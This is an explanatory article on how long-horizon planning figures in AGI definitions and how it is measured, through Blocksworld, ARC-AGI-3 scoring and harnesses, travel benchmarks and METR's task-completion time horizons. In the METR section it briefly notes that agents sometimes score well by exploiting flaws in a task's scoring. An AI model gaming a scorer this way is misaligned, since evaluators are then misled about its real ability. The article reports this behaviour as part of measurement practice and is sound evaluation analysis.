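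Planning is worth one point within an area called on-the-spot reasoning. To earn it, a system must score at least 90% both on Natural Plan, a benchmark of everyday planning problems, and on the Blocksworld part of PlanBench. In one example, the system must plan a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and direct flights connect London with each of the other cities. The stays add up to 16 days, but a travel day counts for both cities. The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

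Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) 27 points in total, with none for planning. They gave GPT-5 (2025) 57 points, including the planning point but none of the ten for storing long-term memories. These totals are out of date, but the scoring is still informative because it tests planning with puzzles that fit on a page, while it measures memory by what a system can recall after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences.

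The definition also leaves out autonomous action. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a system could qualify by solving every travel puzzle it is given, even if it had never managed a trip.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

Planning has a more prominent place in Google DeepMind's newer framework. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. It lists planning as one of six executive functions, the abilities that direct behaviour towards a goal, and also includes it in problem solving, which combines several faculties.

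Their scheme would assign the couple's possible mistakes to different faculties. Forgetting to read the gas meter is a failure of prospective memory, or remembering to do something at the right time. Never thinking of the short let is a planning failure, and keeping the old van booking after the date changed probably shows too little cognitive flexibility.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing each faculty with several kinds of task. The tasks should be new to the system and audited by an independent party. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's result in each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. The highest level they discuss in detail is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. Beating the best person in the sample would be a somewhat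 stronger test, but the uncertainty of the highest score is hard to estimate.

A representative sample of people is a sensible baseline for general ability but a weak one for expert planning. Relocation managers would make up far less than 1% of the sample, so a system at the 99th percentile could still plan an office move worse than nearly all of them. The tests also need work. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* lists executive functions among the five abilities with the largest gap in evaluation and announces a competition to design tests.

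### Economic work and superintelligence

OpenAI's Charter, its mission statement, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The definition doesn't mention planning, but a system could hardly do most managers' or engineers' jobs without it.

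Superintelligence is a higher standard. Hendrycks and colleagues follow philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in defining it as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Business, science and military strategy all depend on long-horizon planning, so a system that planned badly would presumably fall short. The definition doesn't specify how large a margin counts as "greatly" or list the domains.

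| Definition | Is planning named? | Over what horizon? | Against which humans? | How is it tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No, but it raises the score | Unlimited | None | Exact calculation is impossible |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Not as a separate part | Not stated | People who face the same new tasks | ARC-AGI puzzles and games |
| Levels of AGI | Not in the levels | Not stated | Skilled adults, by percentile | No fixed set of tasks |
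| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | Yes, 1 point of 100 | Not stated; the puzzles are short | A well-educated adult | 90% on each of two benchmarks |
| Burnell and colleagues' cognitive profile | Yes, in two faculties | Not stated | Representative adults with secondary education | Unseen tasks, many still to be built |
| OpenAI Charter | No | Not stated | "Humans" | Not stated |
| Superintelligence | No | Not stated | Humans in general | Not stated |

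Universal intelligence is the only definition with a precise entry in the horizon column. Ngo's *t*-AGI would add another, because it compares a system with experts who are given a fixed amount of time.

### Planning without generality

A system can outplan every human in one domain without being general, as chess programs have done for decades. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the Levels of AGI table that lists AlphaGo and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as narrow systems at the virtuoso level. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue has lower universal intelligence than a simple program that records which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess and very little elsewhere. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player,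 while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

This argument is weaker outside games, because planning well takes more general ability when fewer of a domain's rules can be written down in advance. Planning an office move, for example, takes some knowledge of leases, employment law, furniture and how staff react to a longer commute. A system that beat every relocation manager at the whole job would need many of the abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' list, although it might still be poor at music or visual puzzles.

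### Generality without planning

Whether a general system must plan well depends on the definition. Universal intelligence is a sum of an agent's expected rewards across environments, with simpler environments weighted more, so higher rewards in some environments can make up for poor planning in others. Poor planning could still lower the total a lot, because an environment that requires a long horizon can be simple. For example, a lock that opens after exactly a thousand presses takes very little code to describe. A short-sighted agent would therefore do badly in many of the simple environments that carry the most weight.

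"Levels of AGI" requires a competent AGI to reach the level of the median skilled adult on most tasks, so a system could qualify without reaching that level at long-horizon planning. Similarly, a system could meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter while people remained better at planning power grids, provided that it outperformed them at most other work.

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system that lacks any one of the required abilities is not an AGI, but it can still score highly. A system that failed only at planning would get 99 points, which most readers would take to mean that it was almost an AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores for each area lets exceptional strength in one hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about this and recommend publishing the full profile of scores. They give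 the example of a system with 90 points and no long-term memory, which they compare to a person with amnesia.

Burnell and colleagues don't combine the ten faculties into one number, so strong reasoning can't offset weak executive functions. Averaging within a faculty could still hide weak planning. Suppose the median person averages 60 out of 100 across the six executive functions. A system that scored 80 on five of them and zero on planning would average 67 and rank above the median person. A low problem-solving score might still reveal the weakness, since problem solving relies heavily on planning. Burnell and colleagues leave the scoring method open, and publishing a separate planning score would avoid the problem.

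### Is planning the missing part?

Long-horizon planning is arguably a distinct ability that AI systems need before they become general. The slide example supports this, because the agent stayed at the bottom when it had a longer memory but climbed when it looked ahead. A system might also answer exam questions and write short programs very well without ever having to accept a loss now for a gain much later. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, though they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links between faculties and real-world performance.

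The opposing view is that a system with good memory, learning and reliability will be able to plan over long horizons. GPT-5's scores fit this view, since it passed the planning tests but had no long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Developers often compensate by giving a model a very large amount of text to work from, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails to scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Learning matters because people plan using what they learned from experience, as when someone who has moved before knows that a reference check takes two weeks. Reliability matters because models can fail at long tasks even when someone else has supplied the plan, as Sinha and colleagues showed.

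The two views predict different failures. If a tester put every fact relevant to the couple's decision about giving notice on a single page, memory and reliability would hardly matter, so a system that still chose badly would probably lack foresight. A system that failed only at copying the thousand customer records would need better memory or reliability.

On the 2025 evidence, memory and reliability seem the better explanation for why AI systems failed at long tasks. But the point GPT-5 earned for planning tells us little about foresight, because anyone can check the answer to the travel puzzle by counting days, and its conditions don't change unexpectedly. We would need harder planning problems, with all the facts supplied, to learn whether AI systems also have a separate weakness in planning.

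### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

A dispute in September 2026 shows how much the choice of definition matters. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on the model as marking the moment AGI was created. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, Business Standard notes. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

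Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived, but gave no definition or additional evidence. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). He accepted that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming but thought it still did not meet conventional definitions. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

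The case for calling Astra generally intelligent is probably strongest under Chollet's definition, since it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, though it scored 62.7% with the standard harness. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate a system together with its built-in tools, which supports counting the higher score if customers get the same setup. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator. Live Science reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and deterministic and the real world is open-ended.

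The same result would count for much less under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which tests long-term memory in a new session with external tools switched off. Astra wouldn't earn any points for long-term memory by keeping its reasoning during one game. The definition in OpenAI's Charter requires evidence about work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows, but that score doesn't show whether Astra outperforms people unless people have done the same tasks.

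Deciding whether Astra counts as AGI wouldn't show how well it plans over long horizons. Business Standard reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but the consequences of a plan for an office move can take months to appear. Someone deciding whether to let Astra plan the move would need to know how its plans compare with a relocation manager's over that longer period.

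## How is planning measured in puzzles and games with exact rules?

Exact rules make it possible to measure how far a plan falls short of the best one, which nobody can do for a plan to move an office. A short program can check a plan by carrying out its steps, and a *solver*, a program that searches for solutions, can often find the best plan. The shortfall of a person or an AI system is the number of unnecessary steps in a puzzle, or the value lost in a game, such as the half point a chess player gives up by turning a won position into a draw.

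### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue, which could search about 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go has too many possible continuations for that kind of search, so AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which moves to examine. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

These victories showed that machines can plan better than people in chess and Go, but they didn't settle whether machines can do so elsewhere, because both programs had a perfect model of their game. Deep Blue could simulate a sacrifice under the real rules before playing it. The couple moving to Bristol can't rehearse a negotiation with their landlord that way. Chess and Go players also know exactly what counts as winning, see the whole board and learn the result within hours or days.

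### A Blocksworld problem by hand

Blocksworld is much simpler than chess, which makes it easy to see where a plan goes wrong. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024), a paper on planning with language models, reproduces the four actions from PlanBench's version. The player can pick up a block, unstack one block from another, put a block down, or stack one block on another. Only one block can be lifted at a time.

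Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Here are two plans that work:

| Step | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Unstack C from A |
| 2 | Put C down | Put C down |
| 3 | Pick up B | Pick up A |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Stack A on B |
| 5 | Pick up A | Unstack A from B |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Put A down |
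| 7 | | Pick up B |
| 8 | | Stack B on C |
| 9 | | Pick up A |
| 10 | | Stack A on B |

After four steps, each plan has achieved half of the goal. Plan 1 can build on its half, but Plan 2 has to take its half apart. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, and it is a small example of an early choice that looks fine at first but causes problems in later steps.

We can also prove that six steps is the minimum. C has to move because it is on top of A, which must end up elsewhere. B has to move from the table onto C, and A has to move onto B. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to release it, so no plan can use fewer than six. Plan 2 therefore wastes four steps and is 67% longer than necessary. A test that recorded only whether the plan worked would give both plans full marks.

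Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, ignoring where the stacks stand on the table. Five blocks have 501 arrangements and ten have about 59 million. According to *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), PlanBench uses problems with three to five blocks, so a laptop can examine every arrangement almost instantly. Finding the shortest plan gets much harder as blocks are added, but checking that a proposed plan works takes one pass through its steps.

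### How far ahead people look

Counting wasted steps shows how good a plan was but not how far ahead the planner looked. To estimate that, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, studied a version of Four-in-a-Row in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board. The game is much simpler than chess but leaves plenty of room to plan ahead.

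The researchers wrote a program that plays roughly like a person. It scores a position by looking for patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap beside them. It then explores the most promising continuations, drops those that look bad, and occasionally overlooks a pattern. They adjusted the program's settings for each player until its choices matched that player's moves as closely as possible. A player's *planning depth* is how many moves ahead the adjusted program typically looks.

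A player's moves can reveal how far ahead they look. Suppose a player meets 100 traps that are visible only to someone who looks at least four moves ahead. A program that looks two moves ahead falls into half of them, and one that looks four moves ahead falls into a tenth. If the player falls into 12, the four-move program describes that player far better. But someone might also avoid the traps by recognising their shape, without looking ahead. The researchers therefore gave their program separate settings for pattern recognition and search, and checked it against evidence they hadn't used to fit it, including players' response times and eye movements.

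In the study, planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and in more than ten million games played on a mobile app. Experts were also better at remembering and reconstructing positions. The increase in depth supports the view that skilled players look further ahead, which psychologists had long debated for chess.

Planning depth is less useful than move quality for ranking AI systems against people. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its Go matches than Deep Blue did in its chess matches, even though Go has far more possibilities. A system that evaluates positions well can beat one that searches more deeply, so a comparison should start with the quality of the moves and use depth to help explain it.

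### Can language models solve Blocksworld?

Unlike a chess program, a language model isn't built to search through positions. The researchers behind PlanBench had assumed that Blocksworld was easy for people, and they tested this in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). They gave 50 participants the same description of the rules that the models received, and an example problem to practise on. Each person then worked on one problem drawn at random from the 500 used to test the models, writing a plan in their own words before translating it into the permitted actions. Participants earned a bonus if their plan was valid.

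Of the 50 participants, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. Because the sample was small, the true success rate for similar people could plausibly be from 65% to 87%. The result is a fair baseline for adults who have just learned the rules, though practice would surely raise it.

The first language models did much worse. In *PlanBench*'s early trials, GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT-3 failed most kinds of Blocksworld test, and both did best on tests that only restated the goal in a different form. Subbarao Kambhampati, the computer scientist whose group built PlanBench, concluded that such models can't plan on their own. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argue that the models can't reliably check their own plans either. They recommend having a model propose plans while separate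 software checks them and sends back the errors, until a plan passes.

Their most telling evidence came from Mystery Blocksworld, a version that replaces names such as "pick up" and "stack" with unrelated ones. The logical problem stays the same, so the change doesn't affect a solver, but GPT-4's success rate fell almost to zero. This suggests that GPT-4 had relied more on familiar text about stacking blocks than on working out what each action would do.

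Models trained to reason at length before answering changed these results within months. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of this kind. It solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems, compared with 78% for humans, and 52.8% of the Mystery problems. It solved only about 24% of larger problems with 6 to 20 blocks.

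The next year, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared newer models with LAMA, a conventional planning program. They used problems from an international planning competition that are much harder than PlanBench's. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered the models' scores, though by less than in earlier studies.

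The general claim that language models can't plan therefore no longer holds for problems of this kind. Kambhampati's narrower point about checking has held up better, since a model's wrong plan can look as convincing as a right one, and checking a Blocksworld plan takes very little computation. o1-preview did better than the 50 human participants on small problems, but the comparison with LAMA had no human baseline, and few people would want to solve a competition problem by hand.

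### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models had a more basic limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on four puzzles, including Blocksworld, that the researchers could make harder one step at a time. In another of the four, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, with a third peg as a spare. Only one disc can move at a time, and no disc can rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

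The models did well on easier versions, but their accuracy fell to zero once the problems passed a certain size. As the problems approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't acquired a general ability to solve such problems.

Alex Lawsen objected to the Apple researchers' tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. The researchers had asked for every move in full, but a solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, yet the researchers scored the models as failing them. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and no solution exists for six or more pairs if the boat holds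 three. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models he tried could write one.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could have recalled the answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found some support for each side. Models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could give the solution in stages. But when the tests used only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

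One of the Apple team's findings suggests that the Tower of Hanoi failures reveal very little about planning. When the team gave models the exact procedure for solving the puzzle, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. They no longer had to work out a plan, so they probably failed in carrying it out, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiments with running totals. Even if a model's accuracy on each move stayed at 99%, its success rate would fall sharply as discs were added. With no chance to correct mistakes, it would solve the puzzle 93% of the time with three discs, 8% of the time with eight and almost never with ten.

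One of the Apple results is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The Apple researchers suggest that the model had seen few examples of that river crossing during training.

### Trips, shopping and game worlds

Newer benchmarks use problems that resemble everyday planning but keep exact scoring. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. In a travel task, the AI agent must search a database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, averaging 7,708 records per task, and produce an itemised schedule accurate to the minute. The researchers built each task around a solution and added constraints until only one best answer remained. The agent has to look for some of these constraints,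 such as a museum being closed on the planned day. In a shopping task, a more expensive product might qualify for a coupon that makes the whole basket cheaper.

The best model tested, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, completed an average of 44.6% of tasks without an error. It completed 54.2% of the shopping tasks and 35.0% of the trip tasks. With reasoning switched off, the same model averaged 4.5%. These scores are from early 2026 and predate models such as GPT-6 Astra.

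The individual parts of the travel plans were much better than the 35% suggests. GPT-5.2 scored 88.5% for common sense, which covers eight areas such as opening hours and correct costs, and satisfied all of the traveller's personal wishes 83.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this gap as evidence that agents struggle to combine correct steps into a coherent whole. But if the eight areas were equally hard and errors were independent, the model would still get everything right only 0.885⁸ × 0.833 of the time, or about 31%. The actual 35% is slightly higher, so the low score may mostly reflect how many requirements a plan has to meet. Strict scoring still makes sense for a traveller, because a single error, such as reaching the airport after the flight has left, can make the whole plan unusable.

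*HeroBench* (Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) tests longer chains of dependent steps in a simulated fantasy game. To defeat a monster, the model has to work out which equipment would win the fight, which materials and skills it needs to make that equipment, and what order to do everything in. A simulator then carries out the plan. The researchers tested 25 models, including the GPT-5 family, and found much larger differences between them than ordinary reasoning tests show.

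Both benchmarks score AI plans against a correct answer or a simulator and don't measure how well people would do. A model that completes 35% of the trips could do far worse than an ordinary traveller, or better than one who has to read thousands of database records.

### Tests in which players must discover the rules

Planning usually requires people to learn how things work as they go. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025), Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues propose WorldTest, a method that separates this learning from the task. The player first explores an unfamiliar environment with no goal or score. The tester then sets a task in a related environment, so that memorising what happened during exploration isn't enough.

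AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks. In some tasks, the player must predict a hidden part of a scene. In others, the player must notice that a rule has changed or plan a route to a given state. The 517 human participants outperformed all three leading AI models that the researchers tested in 2025. Giving the models more computation helped in only some of the worlds. A system that does well at the prediction tasks but badly at the planning tasks has probably learned the rules but failed to use them.

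ARC-AGI-3 combines these abilities in one score. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has up to seven kinds of action. Players get no explanation of the controls or the aim. The first level is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To rule out lucky wins, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for such games, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The foundation keeps another 110 games private, half of them for testing commercial models.

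### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

The score compares the number of actions that an AI system and people took to finish each level. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the system took *a*, its score for the level is:

*S* = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. But to save money, the foundation stops a system after it has taken five times the human number of actions. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes or however much it costs.

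Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose people need 10 actions for each level, and a system takes 8, 10, 20 and 40 actions for the first four and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1.15, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0:

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 27.7%

The total score is the average over all games, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of its levels that the system has finished. A system that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%. A system can finish four of five levels and score less than 30%.

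For the human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. There, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. This baseline is easier to match than the one used when the benchmark launched, which was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

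When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It says that six or more finished many of the games. An individual tester would therefore have failed some games and scored well below 100%. The baseline for each level also excludes people who didn't finish it, so it describes successful players rather than the average adult.

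### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When *ARC-AGI-3* was published, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games used for commercial models, at 0.50%. Two newer models scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports higher scores for later models, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

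OpenAI argued that its model scored low partly because the test's official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out much of the game again on each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping that reasoning and summarising older material when the conversation got too long. The resulting score was 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since OpenAI calls this a tripling, its starting point was presumably about 13%, so the official score of 7.8% is probably not directly comparable with the 38.3%. Chollet accepted such settings as long as they were available to all customers and not designed for ARC-AGI-3.

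ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its customers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, to the nearest $1,000, at each level of reasoning effort:

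| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

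Astra scored higher at its lowest effort setting with the provider adapter than at its highest effort setting with the standard harness. Retaining earlier work therefore mattered more than extra reasoning on each turn. This fits the view that poor memory had been limiting AI systems on long tasks more than poor foresight had.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so its 62.7% score is better for ranking Astra against other models. The 99.9% score is more natural for comparing Astra with people, since they don't forget their reasoning between moves, but it is the best of six results. A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement, so the benchmark is saturated under those conditions.

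ARC Prize also found that, with the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its notes included ordered lists of the changes it intended to make to a game's mechanisms, which is decent evidence that it was planning several moves ahead.

People were much cheaper, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. Ten people could attempt a game for less than $180, and at least two of them had finished each game in the set. So Astra beats people if the budget is counted in actions but not if it is counted in money, at least at September 2026 prices.

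### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

The rapid rise in scores could partly reflect training on similar games. Opus 5 was developed after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and The Decoder reports that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. When one Witness game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained on ARC-AGI-3's games, and Astra's ability might transfer better to other games. But Astra also came out months after the format became public, so new games in a different style would be a fairer test of how well its ability transfers.

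Scores on the public games are even weaker evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100.0% from July 2026 for Tycho, a harness in which a model builds and tests a working simulation of each game. ARC Prize had already shown that a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. In ARC Prize's earlier trials, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a game, but the model still scored 0% on another game with the same harness.

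Researchers also disagree about whether planning is the main difficulty. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues, in its subtitle, that perception rather than planning governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. The models receive the picture as a grid of numbers, which could hide shapes that people see at a glance. The foundation takes the Duke result as evidence against this, because the same model, with the same kind of input, could play well once it was given a good strategy. That shows the model could read that one game well enough, but perception could still be the obstacle in others.

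An action count can't separate these explanations, because it combines moves spent learning the rules with moves spent carrying out a plan. The foundation also estimates the fewest actions a player who already knows the rules would need. If Astra and the human testers replayed levels they had finished, any actions above that minimum would mostly reflect poor planning or execution. Even then, the plans would be short. In one public game, the first level takes people fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50.

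## What does the task-completion time horizon measure?

An ARC-AGI-3 game typically takes a person about seven minutes, while a software project can take weeks. METR tests AI agents on longer work and reports the result as a task-completion time horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's chart of these horizons the most famous in AI.

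The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People often misread it as how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

### From a set of tasks to one number

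*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the original task set, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1), which had 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. The other seven were the eight-hour research problems of RE-Bench. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing share trades run about 30 times faster without breaking it. A computer scores every task.

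METR paid people to attempt most of the same tasks, and they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Most of them had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and on average they had about five years of experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally received the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

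METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, leaving out failed attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, whereas the ordinary average is five. One very slow person therefore has less effect on the result than they would on the ordinary average.

Each AI agent then attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study, six in later ones), with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. METR's staff also look for attempts that scored well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Some tasks are variations on each other, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. For example, a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated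 ones.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *β* (beta) that best match the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* describes how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. A high *β* means the agent succeeds at nearly all tasks shorter than *h* and fails at nearly all longer ones.

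The slope can be worked out from any two points on the curve. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Setting *p* to 80% in the formula gives *β* · log₂(*h*/*t*) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The first horizon is 10.7 times the second, which is 3.42 doublings, so *β* is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. The whole curve follows from these numbers:

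| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

On this curve, the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The model should fail at more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but complete more than a fifth of tasks that take a person a full working week. The one-week estimate is an extrapolation well beyond most of the tasks METR had tested, so it could easily be wrong.

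### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by *h*:

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for copying customer records without a mistake, with minutes in place of records. It fixes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, because *p* is 80% when *t* = *h* · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*. An agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes should have an 80% horizon of about 32 minutes.

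The observed ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is smaller than Ord's model predicts. In METR's original study, it was roughly 0.17 to 0.25. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

A ratio below 0.32 means that failures per minute become rarer as tasks get longer. Agents might really become less likely to fail as they work, for example because they test and correct their work. But the same pattern appears if tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of the tasks of every length and one hour on the other half. Ord's model then holds exactly for each half. Across all the tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22.

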